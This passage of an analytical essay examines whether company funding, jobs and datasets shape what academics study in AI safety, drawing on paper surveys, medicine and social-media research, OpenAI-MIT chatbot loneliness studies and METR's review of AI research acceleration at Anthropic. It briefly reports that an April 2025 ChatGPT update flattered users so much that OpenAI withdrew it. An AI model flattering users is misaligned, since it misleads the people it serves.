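These examples show that some research now exists in the gaps, but not how much. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the newest survey of the field, suggests that the gaps were still large at the end of 2025. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 19 were mainly about multi-agent safety, 3 about model organisms and 2 about control. The counts include all authors, without separating companies from universities. They also leave out work that companies posted on their own websites but never presented at a conference, which may be a good deal of the work on these topics.

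### Two meanings of "deployment-relevant"

People who worry about company influence often say that it draws safety research towards "deployment-relevant" problems. The phrase can mean research that helps a company release a product, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or research on a product's effects after release, such as whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier. A company could want a great deal of the first kind and very little of the second.

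Some sources appear to disagree only because they use "deployment" to mean different things. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers AI research in general, companies lean towards deployment and universities towards basic research. Its examples of deployment research are about running models quickly and efficiently at large scale. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies neglect deployment, by which they mean the effects on users and society.

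If "deployment-relevant" means helping a company release a product, the evidence mostly supports the claim. At least 50 of the 80 papers in the 2024 review were on human feedback, robustness or tests for dangerous abilities, all of which a company can use to prepare a model for release. The companies' high rate of papers on hallucinations and coding errors also supports the claim, since customers notice those faults immediately.

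Almost any successful alignment method will help a company release a product, so a company that cared only about safety might well have published the same 31 papers. Training on human feedback, for example, was first developed as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Methods that make a product safer but less useful would be a better test of motive. Unlearning is the clearest example among the topics in the review. Companies had published only two papers on it, which would fit a commercial motive, but that is too few to be strong evidence. The 19 papers on interpretability suggest the opposite, because a company can sell a chatbot without explaining how it works.

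Content filters don't fit the claim either. Companies need them to release a chatbot, yet only four of the 9,439 papers in the sample dealt with moderation and filtering. The companies have certainly worked on filters, but they presumably publish little about them because the details would help competitors and people trying to get around the filters. Paper counts are therefore a poor guide to what companies study, probably most of all for the work closest to the product.

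If "deployment-relevant" means studying the product after release, the evidence contradicts the claim. Companies hold the usage logs, but relative to their size they publish less than universities on misinformation, medicine and finance. Universities are not far ahead, however, and do little to make up for what companies leave out. About 94% of their papers also fall outside the eight high-risk subjects, and they publish on persuasion and flattery at no higher a rate than companies do.

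### Are the popular problems the tractable ones?

Part of the same claim is that companies favour "tractable" problems. A problem may be tractable because someone is likely to solve it, or because a researcher can quickly run an experiment on it and get a numerical result. Critics of company influence usually seem to mean the second.

No study has graded safety topics by how quickly they yield results and then compared companies with universities. Silva comes closest, by recording what kind of evidence each paper used. About 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, which are scores a program can calculate, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. Only 1.1% included a study of people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system.

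Company staff can't account for most of the reliance on automated scores. Fewer than 3% of the language-processing papers that Bosten and Kleinberg counted had only company authors. Unless safety research is very different, academics helped write the great majority of these safety papers, so they rely on automated scores too.

Silva's narrow definition of safety affects the result. It covers work on highly capable systems that may be misaligned, misused or out of control, and puts most work on discrimination and privacy in a separate class, ethics. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 10.5% included a study of people and 4.8% drew on deployed systems. Combining the two classes comes closer to the broad definition of safety that Strauss and colleagues use. About 7% of the combined papers studied people and 3.4% drew on deployed systems, which are still low rates but several times those for safety papers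 alone.

The number of papers in each class depends on how the classes are defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from a similar set of conferences and found almost equal numbers on safety and on ethics, because they counted robustness and explanation as safety. They also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. They suggest that tractability is part of the reason, since engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into a change to a model. Ethics researchers complain that safety research takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming.

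Silva focuses on one of those harms. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities by name. Silva concedes that this is partly because the definitions class most research on social bias as ethics. But the papers' own wording doesn't depend on those definitions, and only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. Several of the others showed that filters for toxic text, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English. Researchers can measure this bias quite easily by running a filter on posts in two dialects and comparing the error rates, so a lack of quick tests probably doesn't explain its absence from safety research.

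Other topics also don't fit the pattern that problems with quick tests are the most popular. Tests for dangerous abilities are often just lists of questions with known answers, yet Silva found only 11 papers mainly about them. Companies may report such tests when they release a model instead of presenting them at conferences, and some results are too dangerous to publish. Interpretability is a hard problem, yet it is the largest topic, with 761 papers. Together with red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training, it makes up 72% of safety papers. Researchers can work on all three with a model and some computers, without recruiting anyone or asking an institution for its records.

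"Tractable" is therefore a fair description only if it means easy to experiment on, not likely to be solved, and in that sense it also describes academic research. Testing whether companies favour such problems more than academics do would require estimating how much money and time a first publishable result takes on each topic, then comparing where company, university and joint papers fall on that scale.

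### Why so few studies involve people

Research with human participants can cost far more than computational research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. One interviewee had to abandon a planned $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, so the abandoned study would have cost as much as more than 300 such papers. These are two people's estimates, and the $300,000 study sounds unusually expensive, but even a much smaller difference would influence what research a department does.

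The survey asked how much each of twelve obstacles had held people back, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Worries about careers and publication scored only about 1. Not knowing the methods also held back technical researchers (1.9, against 0.9 for those with a background in social research). In every discipline that Bo and colleagues compared, people valued research with participants more than their own work reflected, so preference alone doesn't explain the shortage.

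However, researchers' tastes play some part. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people than social researchers did, and several interviewees said their supervisors had discouraged it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Companies update their products so often that a careful trial of people working with AI can end after the model it tests has been replaced. One interviewee also thought that existing trials of this kind were poorly designed and badly controlled. Other researchers can at least repeat a computational test cheaply on the next model.

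Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and about 71% of their respondents were academics. The interviewees volunteered, so they probably liked this kind of research more than most of their colleagues do. None of the twelve obstacles involved a company refusing to share data or disapproving of a topic, so the survey doesn't measure how much companies discourage such work. It does show that academics have many reasons to test models instead of people even when no company is involved. Some of the pattern in the paper counts would therefore very likely exist without any partnerships.

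Companies have begun to study more closely how people use their models. Bo and colleagues write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concentrated until "very recently" on what models can do and gave less attention to how people use them. In March 2025, the last month in the count by Strauss and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and MIT published a trial of how weeks of chatbot use affected people's loneliness and dependence. Anthropic's usage-data pilot came a year later. Maganur and Kejriwal found limited evidence that joint papers were becoming more common in human-computer interaction, the branch of computer science that most often studies users. They found no such evidence in the other fields they compared.

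### China, where universities lead

In China, universities do much of the research on the safety of advanced AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published its latest survey of the field in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures. Of the 28 research groups that Concordia AI considers most important, 20 are at universities. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute rather than a company, had an author on about one paper in ten.

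Chinese AI companies publish safety test results for few of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private. The total covers every release, so a minor variant of an older model counts as much as a new flagship.

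China, where universities lead the field, could in principle provide a useful comparison. If companies keep research on released products scarce, there should be more of it in China. By 2024 Chinese groups were already working on alignment among several agents, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues found nothing from the three Western companies. But Concordia AI's headline figures give the number of papers and groups, not the topics the universities chose. Leading Chinese universities also have company partners, and they depend heavily on a state with its own views about which harms deserve study. If their topics differed from those of American universities, company influence would be only one of several possible explanations.

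## Do company ties change what academics choose to study?

Academics with company ties might write more about interpretability than other academics for either of two reasons. Companies may have drawn them away from other topics with money, data or the prospect of a job (redirection), or may have chosen academics who already studied interpretability (selection). A count of papers would look the same in both cases.

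Writers on company influence often overlook this difficulty. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the move of AI research into companies already affects which safety questions get attention, citing paper counts by Strauss and colleagues. Those counts measure what companies publish, not whether any academic changed topic.

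### How selection can change a field

Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that selection can mislead a whole field even though nobody gives up a question they wanted to study. Their main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s many cardiologists thought these drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs sometimes made the heartbeat worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks.

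The drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who held the same views as before he worked with the companies, kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential. His quick measure slowly became the usual one, even among researchers with no company money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

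To check that unconscious bias wasn't doing the work, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whom money cannot sway. Each researcher can give patients a drug or withhold it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45%. In each round a researcher treats 50 to 100 patients in the way she thinks best, then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using her own results and her colleagues'. Researchers define success differently, so some methods make the drug look better than it is. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer copies the method of someone who is still there. If researcher *k* treats *E*ₖ patients a round, the chance that the newcomer copies her is

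*E*ₖ / (the total for all researchers).

A company funds extra patients only for researchers whose method overstates the drug's benefit by more than a set margin. The community then settles on the better treatment less often, and this effect grows as the company spends more. If all researchers define success the same way, the company can't favour some over others, and its funding doesn't have this effect.

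The simulated researchers never question each other's methods, which makes them easier to mislead than real ones. Real cardiologists eventually ran the decisive trial, and several researchers with industry funding helped lead it.

Holman and Bruner's model is about methods, but a similar process can affect topics. Suppose five university groups work on topic A and five on topic B, each writing two papers a year. A company that likes topic A gives grants to three of the five A groups, which then double their output. Topic A now has 16 papers a year and topic B still has 10, so A's share has risen from 50% to 62% although nobody changed topic. If new doctoral students choose topics in proportion to the papers they see, 62% of them will also choose A, and the company's selection of groups will have changed the field's research agenda.

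A public funder can make this better or worse. In the table, it has enough money for six more papers a year.

| Funding | Papers on A | Papers on B | Share on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Company grants to three groups on A | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Company grants, plus public money for the three most productive groups | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Company grants, plus public money shared equally among all ten groups | 19 | 13 | 59% |

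Rewarding the most productive groups gives more funding to those the company already chose to fund, even though it seems fair. Holman and Bruner found the same in their simulations, where public grants for the most productive researchers made the community less reliable, while grants that ignored company-funded output made it more reliable.

The comparison with heart drugs is limited because the cardiologists came to believe something false, whereas a field with 62% of its papers on topic A may have made no mistakes. Its researchers have learned less about topic B, and how much that matters depends on what B is.

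### Medicine and food

Medicine and public health have the longest record of research on this question. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies on how companies affect research agendas, in fields from tobacco to mining. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies favour work on things they can sell. Food companies, for example, tend to pay for studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets. Each of these 19 studies covers a single point in time, so all of their results could be explained by companies funding academics who already worked on those topics.

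Another seven studies used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. The documents describe plans to reshape whole fields by promoting research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them from lawsuits. The companies spread these agendas through conferences, committees and other joint initiatives. This is good evidence that some companies meant to redirect research, but the plans alone don't show how many scientists followed them.

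In the last ten studies, researchers described their own experience, and those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. This is the most direct evidence of redirection in the review, but it depends on people knowing why they changed topic. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that people may not notice outside influences on their own agendas. It adds that some earlier studies found that partnerships skew academic research towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. Most of these earlier studies looked only at researchers with direct company links, so they would miss any influence on other researchers.

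A related study by Fabbri and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether companies change what academics study or fund those already studying topics that suit them. Among research projects sponsored by food companies, about 40% concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Coca-Cola has an obvious interest in research that links obesity to a lack of exercise, but a physiologist who had studied exercise for twenty years could accept its funding without changing topic. The sample is also narrow, since only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail about their projects to analyse.

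### What happens when public money disappears

Following the same researchers before and after their funding changes is a better way to tell whether funding redirects their work. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) does this with grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compares researchers in narrow fields where federal funding suddenly and temporarily fell by at least 40% with researchers in fields that had no such cut. Congress made the budget decisions, so a researcher's preference for applied work could not have caused the cut. A lasting preference of that kind also can't explain the result, because the study measures changes within each person's career.

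After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%. Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and most of the lost papers were basic research or the kind of work that other scientists cite heavily. But researchers became roughly twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent. When a private firm owned a patent, that firm had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

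The same people thus produced different work when their funding changed, which selection alone cannot explain. But the cut left researchers with less money and made a larger share of it private, and someone may drop a basic research project because she can no longer afford it. Babina and colleagues reply that a shortage of money would not explain the rise in patents. That is right, but more patents don't necessarily mean that researchers changed topics. Companies often claim ownership of results in their contracts, so a chemist might study the same reaction as before and patent what she would once have published.

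Babina and colleagues provide strong evidence that funding affects what researchers do with their results, but weaker evidence about whether it affects which questions they ask. They cite two studies in the health sciences, by Myers and by Byrski and colleagues, which found that the direction of research does not respond much to money and market opportunities. Scientists spend years learning their subject, so it takes a large grant to make them switch to a new one.

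Government funding cuts may soon test whether company ties change what AI safety researchers study. In 2004 the US government cut the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. In early 2025 the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, affecting about 3,800 projects, according to *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026). If academics respond as they did to the earlier cuts, some will turn to companies.

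### Social media research

The field most like AI safety is research on social media, where companies control the product, the data and much of the funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosable industry ties behind about half of 295 papers from leading journals. They also sorted the papers into five topics by comparing their citations. If ties had nothing to do with topic, about half the papers on each topic would have one. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. Ties were more common than expected in research on users sharing misinformation, and sparse in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves.

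The misinformation papers often described experiments in which people decide whether to share false headlines. Researchers can run such experiments with paid volunteers, so a need for company data probably doesn't explain the ties. Companies benefit from research that treats misinformation as a problem of careless users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing a post. Exceptions include the joint study of the 2020 US election, for which Meta changed some users' feeds.

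Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether ties changed researchers' priorities or companies supported researchers whose priorities already suited them. Most company support went to a tenth of the authors, and authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie. This looks like the pattern Holman and Bruner describe, in which a company makes a few chosen people more productive, but companies may also seek out scientists because they are already prominent.

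Only 20% of the papers revealed any link to a company in an author's affiliation, a declaration of interests or the acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the papers for which the editor was known, and the published papers disclosed none of those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because they had to infer the ties of anonymous reviewers from those of 82 reviewers who had let the journals name them.

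Poor disclosure also makes it harder to tell whether company ties change what academics study. If someone compared the 20% of papers with a visible link to the other 80%, more than a third of the supposedly independent papers would have ties too, so the two groups would look more alike than they should.

### A test that found little difference

For AI research in general, the main evidence against a large effect comes from Yamauchi and Katsurai. They took 1,919 joint papers from two AI conferences and 18,353 papers with no company author, and trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to tell the two groups apart by their abstracts. If company partners changed what academics study, the abstracts should differ between the groups.

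Company ties mostly didn't change what academics chose to study. Yamauchi and Katsurai tested whether SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, could tell joint industry-academic papers from others. With equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. With the papers in their real proportions, it barely beat a program that labelled every paper as not joint. Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that joint papers differ little in content from the rest. They also found that an academic was first author of about 80% of joint papers in most years, which suggests that academics usually led the work.

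The abstract of their paper describes the content as "not significantly different", but they report no test of statistical significance, and the gap between 49% and 61% is probably real. They set aside a tenth of the papers for testing, which would be about 384 abstracts when the two groups are equal in size. A program guessing at random would get 61% of 384 right less than once in ten thousand attempts. Joint papers therefore seem to differ a little, though their program may have picked up differences in wording, such as references to online shopping, rather than in the questions studied. The result counts against any claim that company partners have transformed academic AI research, because a change that large would surely have been easier to detect.

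It is much weaker evidence about safety. Safety papers made up about 3% of the conference papers that Silva classified. If the share were the same here, and joint safety papers were so distinctive that SciBERT classified every safety paper correctly, its overall accuracy would rise only from 61% to about 62%. The most frequent company partners were Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and Alibaba. Google had only 57 joint papers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten.

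Comparing abstracts can also miss important differences between studies. One paper might measure sycophancy in invented conversations and another in real users' conversations over six months. Both abstracts would mention chatbots, users and sycophancy, but only the second study would need a company's logs. Finally, the comparison group contained every paper without a company co-author, including those by academics with company grants or past company jobs. As in the social media research, this makes the two groups look more alike.

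### Jobs, benchmarks and citations

Most academics who might be influenced by a company have never written a paper with one. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that 11.4% of papers from 2020 to 2024 in machine learning, the field of most technical safety work, involved a company partner. A large effect on academics would therefore have to come mainly through channels other than joint papers.

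The job market is one tie between companies and academics. In 2011, new AI PhD graduates in the United States went to companies and universities in almost equal numbers. By 2022, about 71% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on how AI companies are drawing researchers out of universities. The article also cites a study of some 42,000 American AI researchers, in which those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40. The best-paid 1% at companies earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% at universities.

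Doctoral students choose their thesis topics several years before they apply for jobs. If seven in ten of their predecessors went to companies, they have good reason to pick topics a company might hire them for, even if no one from a company speaks to them. The link between research and hiring is more visible in the fellowships, since over a third of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company. None of this shows that students choose topics for this reason. Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated worries about careers and publishing as a minor obstacle to studies with human participants.

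Hiring can also push university research in the opposite direction. If two of the five groups on topic A in the earlier example leave for a company before the company gives any grants, A's share of the university papers falls from 50% to 38%. Companies have hired some prominent academics for safety work. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, moved to Google DeepMind because she needed its data, computing power and budget. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious prize in his field in July 2026 and announced within minutes that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. This is a clear case of a company redirecting an academic's work, but towards safety and out of the university.

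When academics leave for AI companies, the subjects those companies neglect may suffer most. Since May 2026, Google and Anthropic have hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs. All three can presumably continue studying that subject, but their new employers have a stake in the findings. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

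Companies can also influence what academics study by releasing benchmarks and datasets. In 2022 Anthropic released a large collection of human judgements on which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. A student with a new alignment method can download it, train a small model and compare her results with other people's. No such collection exists for studying how a year of chatbot use affects a marriage. The dataset makes one kind of question easier to study without making others harder, and most researchers would be glad to have it, but it may still change what they work on next.

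A measure can also carry its maker's assumptions into independent work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* uses the example of a Twitter study of notes that users attach to misleading posts. The study measured how far sharing fell after a note appeared, and the notes seemed to work well. But most of the sharing had happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have produced a very different result. New studies tend to borrow designs from older ones, so academics with no company tie can end up repeating such a choice. If an AI company's test for flattery covered only single replies, that limitation could spread in the same way. Counting the academic safety papers that use company datasets, and recording what their authors studied before, would show how much this matters.

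The evidence on citations is more detailed but suggests a smaller effect. Gnewuch and colleagues compared papers from leading AI conferences by funding source. Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for those with public or charitable funding and 10 for those that acknowledged no funding. Academics who want to be cited might therefore choose topics that companies fund. However, some of the most cited company papers introduce tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and researchers who use a tool cite it whatever topic they study.

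Gnewuch and colleagues call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. But publicly funded and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite their own kind. Company-funded papers also cited a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their citations going to the ten most cited fields, against 72% for unfunded papers. The works they cited were about three months newer. These differences are small, and the data end in 2022. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. Squaring it gives the share of variation explained, which is less than 2%, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and colleagues give.

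### Other reasons for the same pattern

Academic safety research might favour questions about models over questions about users even if companies paid for none of it, partly because some charitable funders worry about human extinction. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, roughly four times what the AI companies' joint fund has raised in total. The foundation's list of 21 research areas dealt almost entirely with how models behave and what happens inside them. An academic who moved from privacy to interpretability in 2025 may have been following this money rather than a company's. The two sources of funding are hard to separate completely, because the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

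Publication is a second reason, because conferences have deadlines every few months and an experiment that a program can score is much easier to finish in time than a study of people. This affects researchers outside universities too. Commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, one reader said that most participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that academics find uninteresting. One reader's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers' tastes can limit which topics get published even without company involvement.

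Researchers' own beliefs may matter more than either. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will want to know whether models deceive their developers, and will probably see loneliness among chatbot users as less urgent. People with these worries built many of their own institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and nonprofits, which have more money and move faster, now do much of the safety work that academics might once have done. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academic research. A student who wants that community's respect has a reason to study the questions it considers important.

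Such beliefs can also keep people away from companies. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a safety advocate advises engineers never to work for the leading AI companies, arguing that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. A student who took this advice might still spend her doctorate on interpretability. Her topic would match the companies' interests, but she would hardly have chosen it to get a job with them.

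These explanations predict somewhat different research topics. If companies' commercial needs were decisive, academics should write a lot about hallucinations and filters. If fear of extinction were decisive, they should also write about control and model organisms, yet Silva found only five conference papers mainly on those two topics. Publication incentives better explain why there are so few, since a new topic has few established tests and few reviewers who know it. Fear of extinction and the wish to publish could both explain why interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count, while commercial needs explain it less well. All of these causes probably contribute, but a count of topics can't show how much each one does.

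### A study that could tell them apart

A lottery could help show whether company funding changes what academics study or goes to academics who already study what the company wants. For example, an AI company with 400 suitable applicants for 200 research fellowships could draw the names at random. Researchers would then compare the topics of each applicant's papers from before the company announced the scheme with those from the five years after the draw, and check whether the winners' topics changed differently from the other applicants'. They would need to include people who leave academia, and whoever sorts the papers by topic shouldn't know who won.

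Suppose that 30% of all academic safety papers are on topics that help companies release products. Among fellowship applicants' earlier papers, the share is 40% for both winners and losers. Five years later, it is 55% for the winners and 45% for the losers. The initial 10-point gap between the applicants and the field is due to selection, because it existed before anyone received a fellowship. The losers' 5-point rise reflects other changes in the field. The winners' share rose by 15 points, so the fellowship caused 10 points of that rise.

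The number of papers matters as well as the share on each topic. If the winners kept the same mix of topics but wrote twice as many papers, the company would have changed the field's output just by choosing whom to support. The lottery would be a very small burden, since the company has to turn away half the applicants anyway. But the company would give up the right to choose its favourites, and it might limit the draw to applicants it found equally good.

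Applicants who lose the lottery might keep adjusting their topics to apply again, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller than it is. A lottery also can't measure the influence of jobs or benchmarks on people who never apply. Sudden changes in company policy would help there, such as when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within months of offering grants for research on the team's questions. If grant holders returned to their earlier topics when the money ran out, the money had probably kept them on the team's questions.

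If Anthropic extends its usage-data pilot, it could run a similar test by admitting qualified research groups in random order. If the groups admitted first started many more studies of real users than those still waiting, that would show that lack of access had been holding such research back. If they kept testing models with invented prompts instead, the reason would more likely lie in the universities.

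## What has joint work found, and what was found without companies?

Without such an experiment, the case for partnerships rests mainly on their results. Defenders can point to findings that outsiders could not have reached alone, including some that were awkward for the company. It helps to know who chose each question, what access was needed to answer it, and what outsiders have found without a partner.

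### Loneliness and ChatGPT

In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million real conversations. A language model checked each one for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot using a pet name, so no person had to read it. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website.

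Even among the heavy users, most conversations showed few or none of these signs. They were common only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, most users showed the signs as often as before or less often, while a small group showed them more often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

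The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked people to use a specially prepared ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

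After adjustment for time spent, people with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people with text. The neutral voice lowered loneliness by about 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, on which participants' starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. These advantages faded among those who used the chatbot longest. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

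The trial cannot show that heavy use causes loneliness, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and the topic at random but let people decide how long to talk. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have both become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

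Kate Devlin of King's College London, who was not involved, told *MIT Technology Review* that it is hard to infer what chatbot use means in someone's life from the output of emotion classifiers. A more serious weakness is that everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Loneliness fell a little on average, and Fang and colleagues concede that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants received $100 each, so adding a comparison group of 109 people who only filled in the questionnaires would have cost about $11,000 in payments. Without that group, the researchers could compare several ways of building ChatGPT, which is useful to OpenAI, but could not tell whether people would have been better off not using it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI objected to such a group, and the researchers may have been more interested in chatbot design.

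The MIT group could have run a similar trial without OpenAI by paying for ordinary accounts, though it would have had less control over the chatbot's personality. Only OpenAI could search the logs, follow the same users for months and match their survey answers to their behaviour. But the logs were not enough. According to Phang and colleagues, they lack basic facts about users, such as gender, and people should give consent before anyone experiments on their emotional well-being. Each study therefore supplied something the other lacked, so of all these cases, this one best supports joint work.

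OpenAI published the results even though they were mildly embarrassing for the company. Their effect on the product is hard to establish. In April 2025, about a month after the first results were published, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks in August, and in October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By then the parents of a teenager who had killed himself were suing the company, so the research was at most one of several reasons for these changes.

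### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

Defenders of partnerships also argue that partners can publish conclusions the company disputes. METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a good test of this claim. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

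Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On a composite of many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

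Readers cannot check much of this. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

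The main finding may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research speed has doubled. That same week, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

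METR's comments on Anthropic's August risk report were less comfortable for the company. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Someone who had read only the public version could not have noticed this difference. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but it thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

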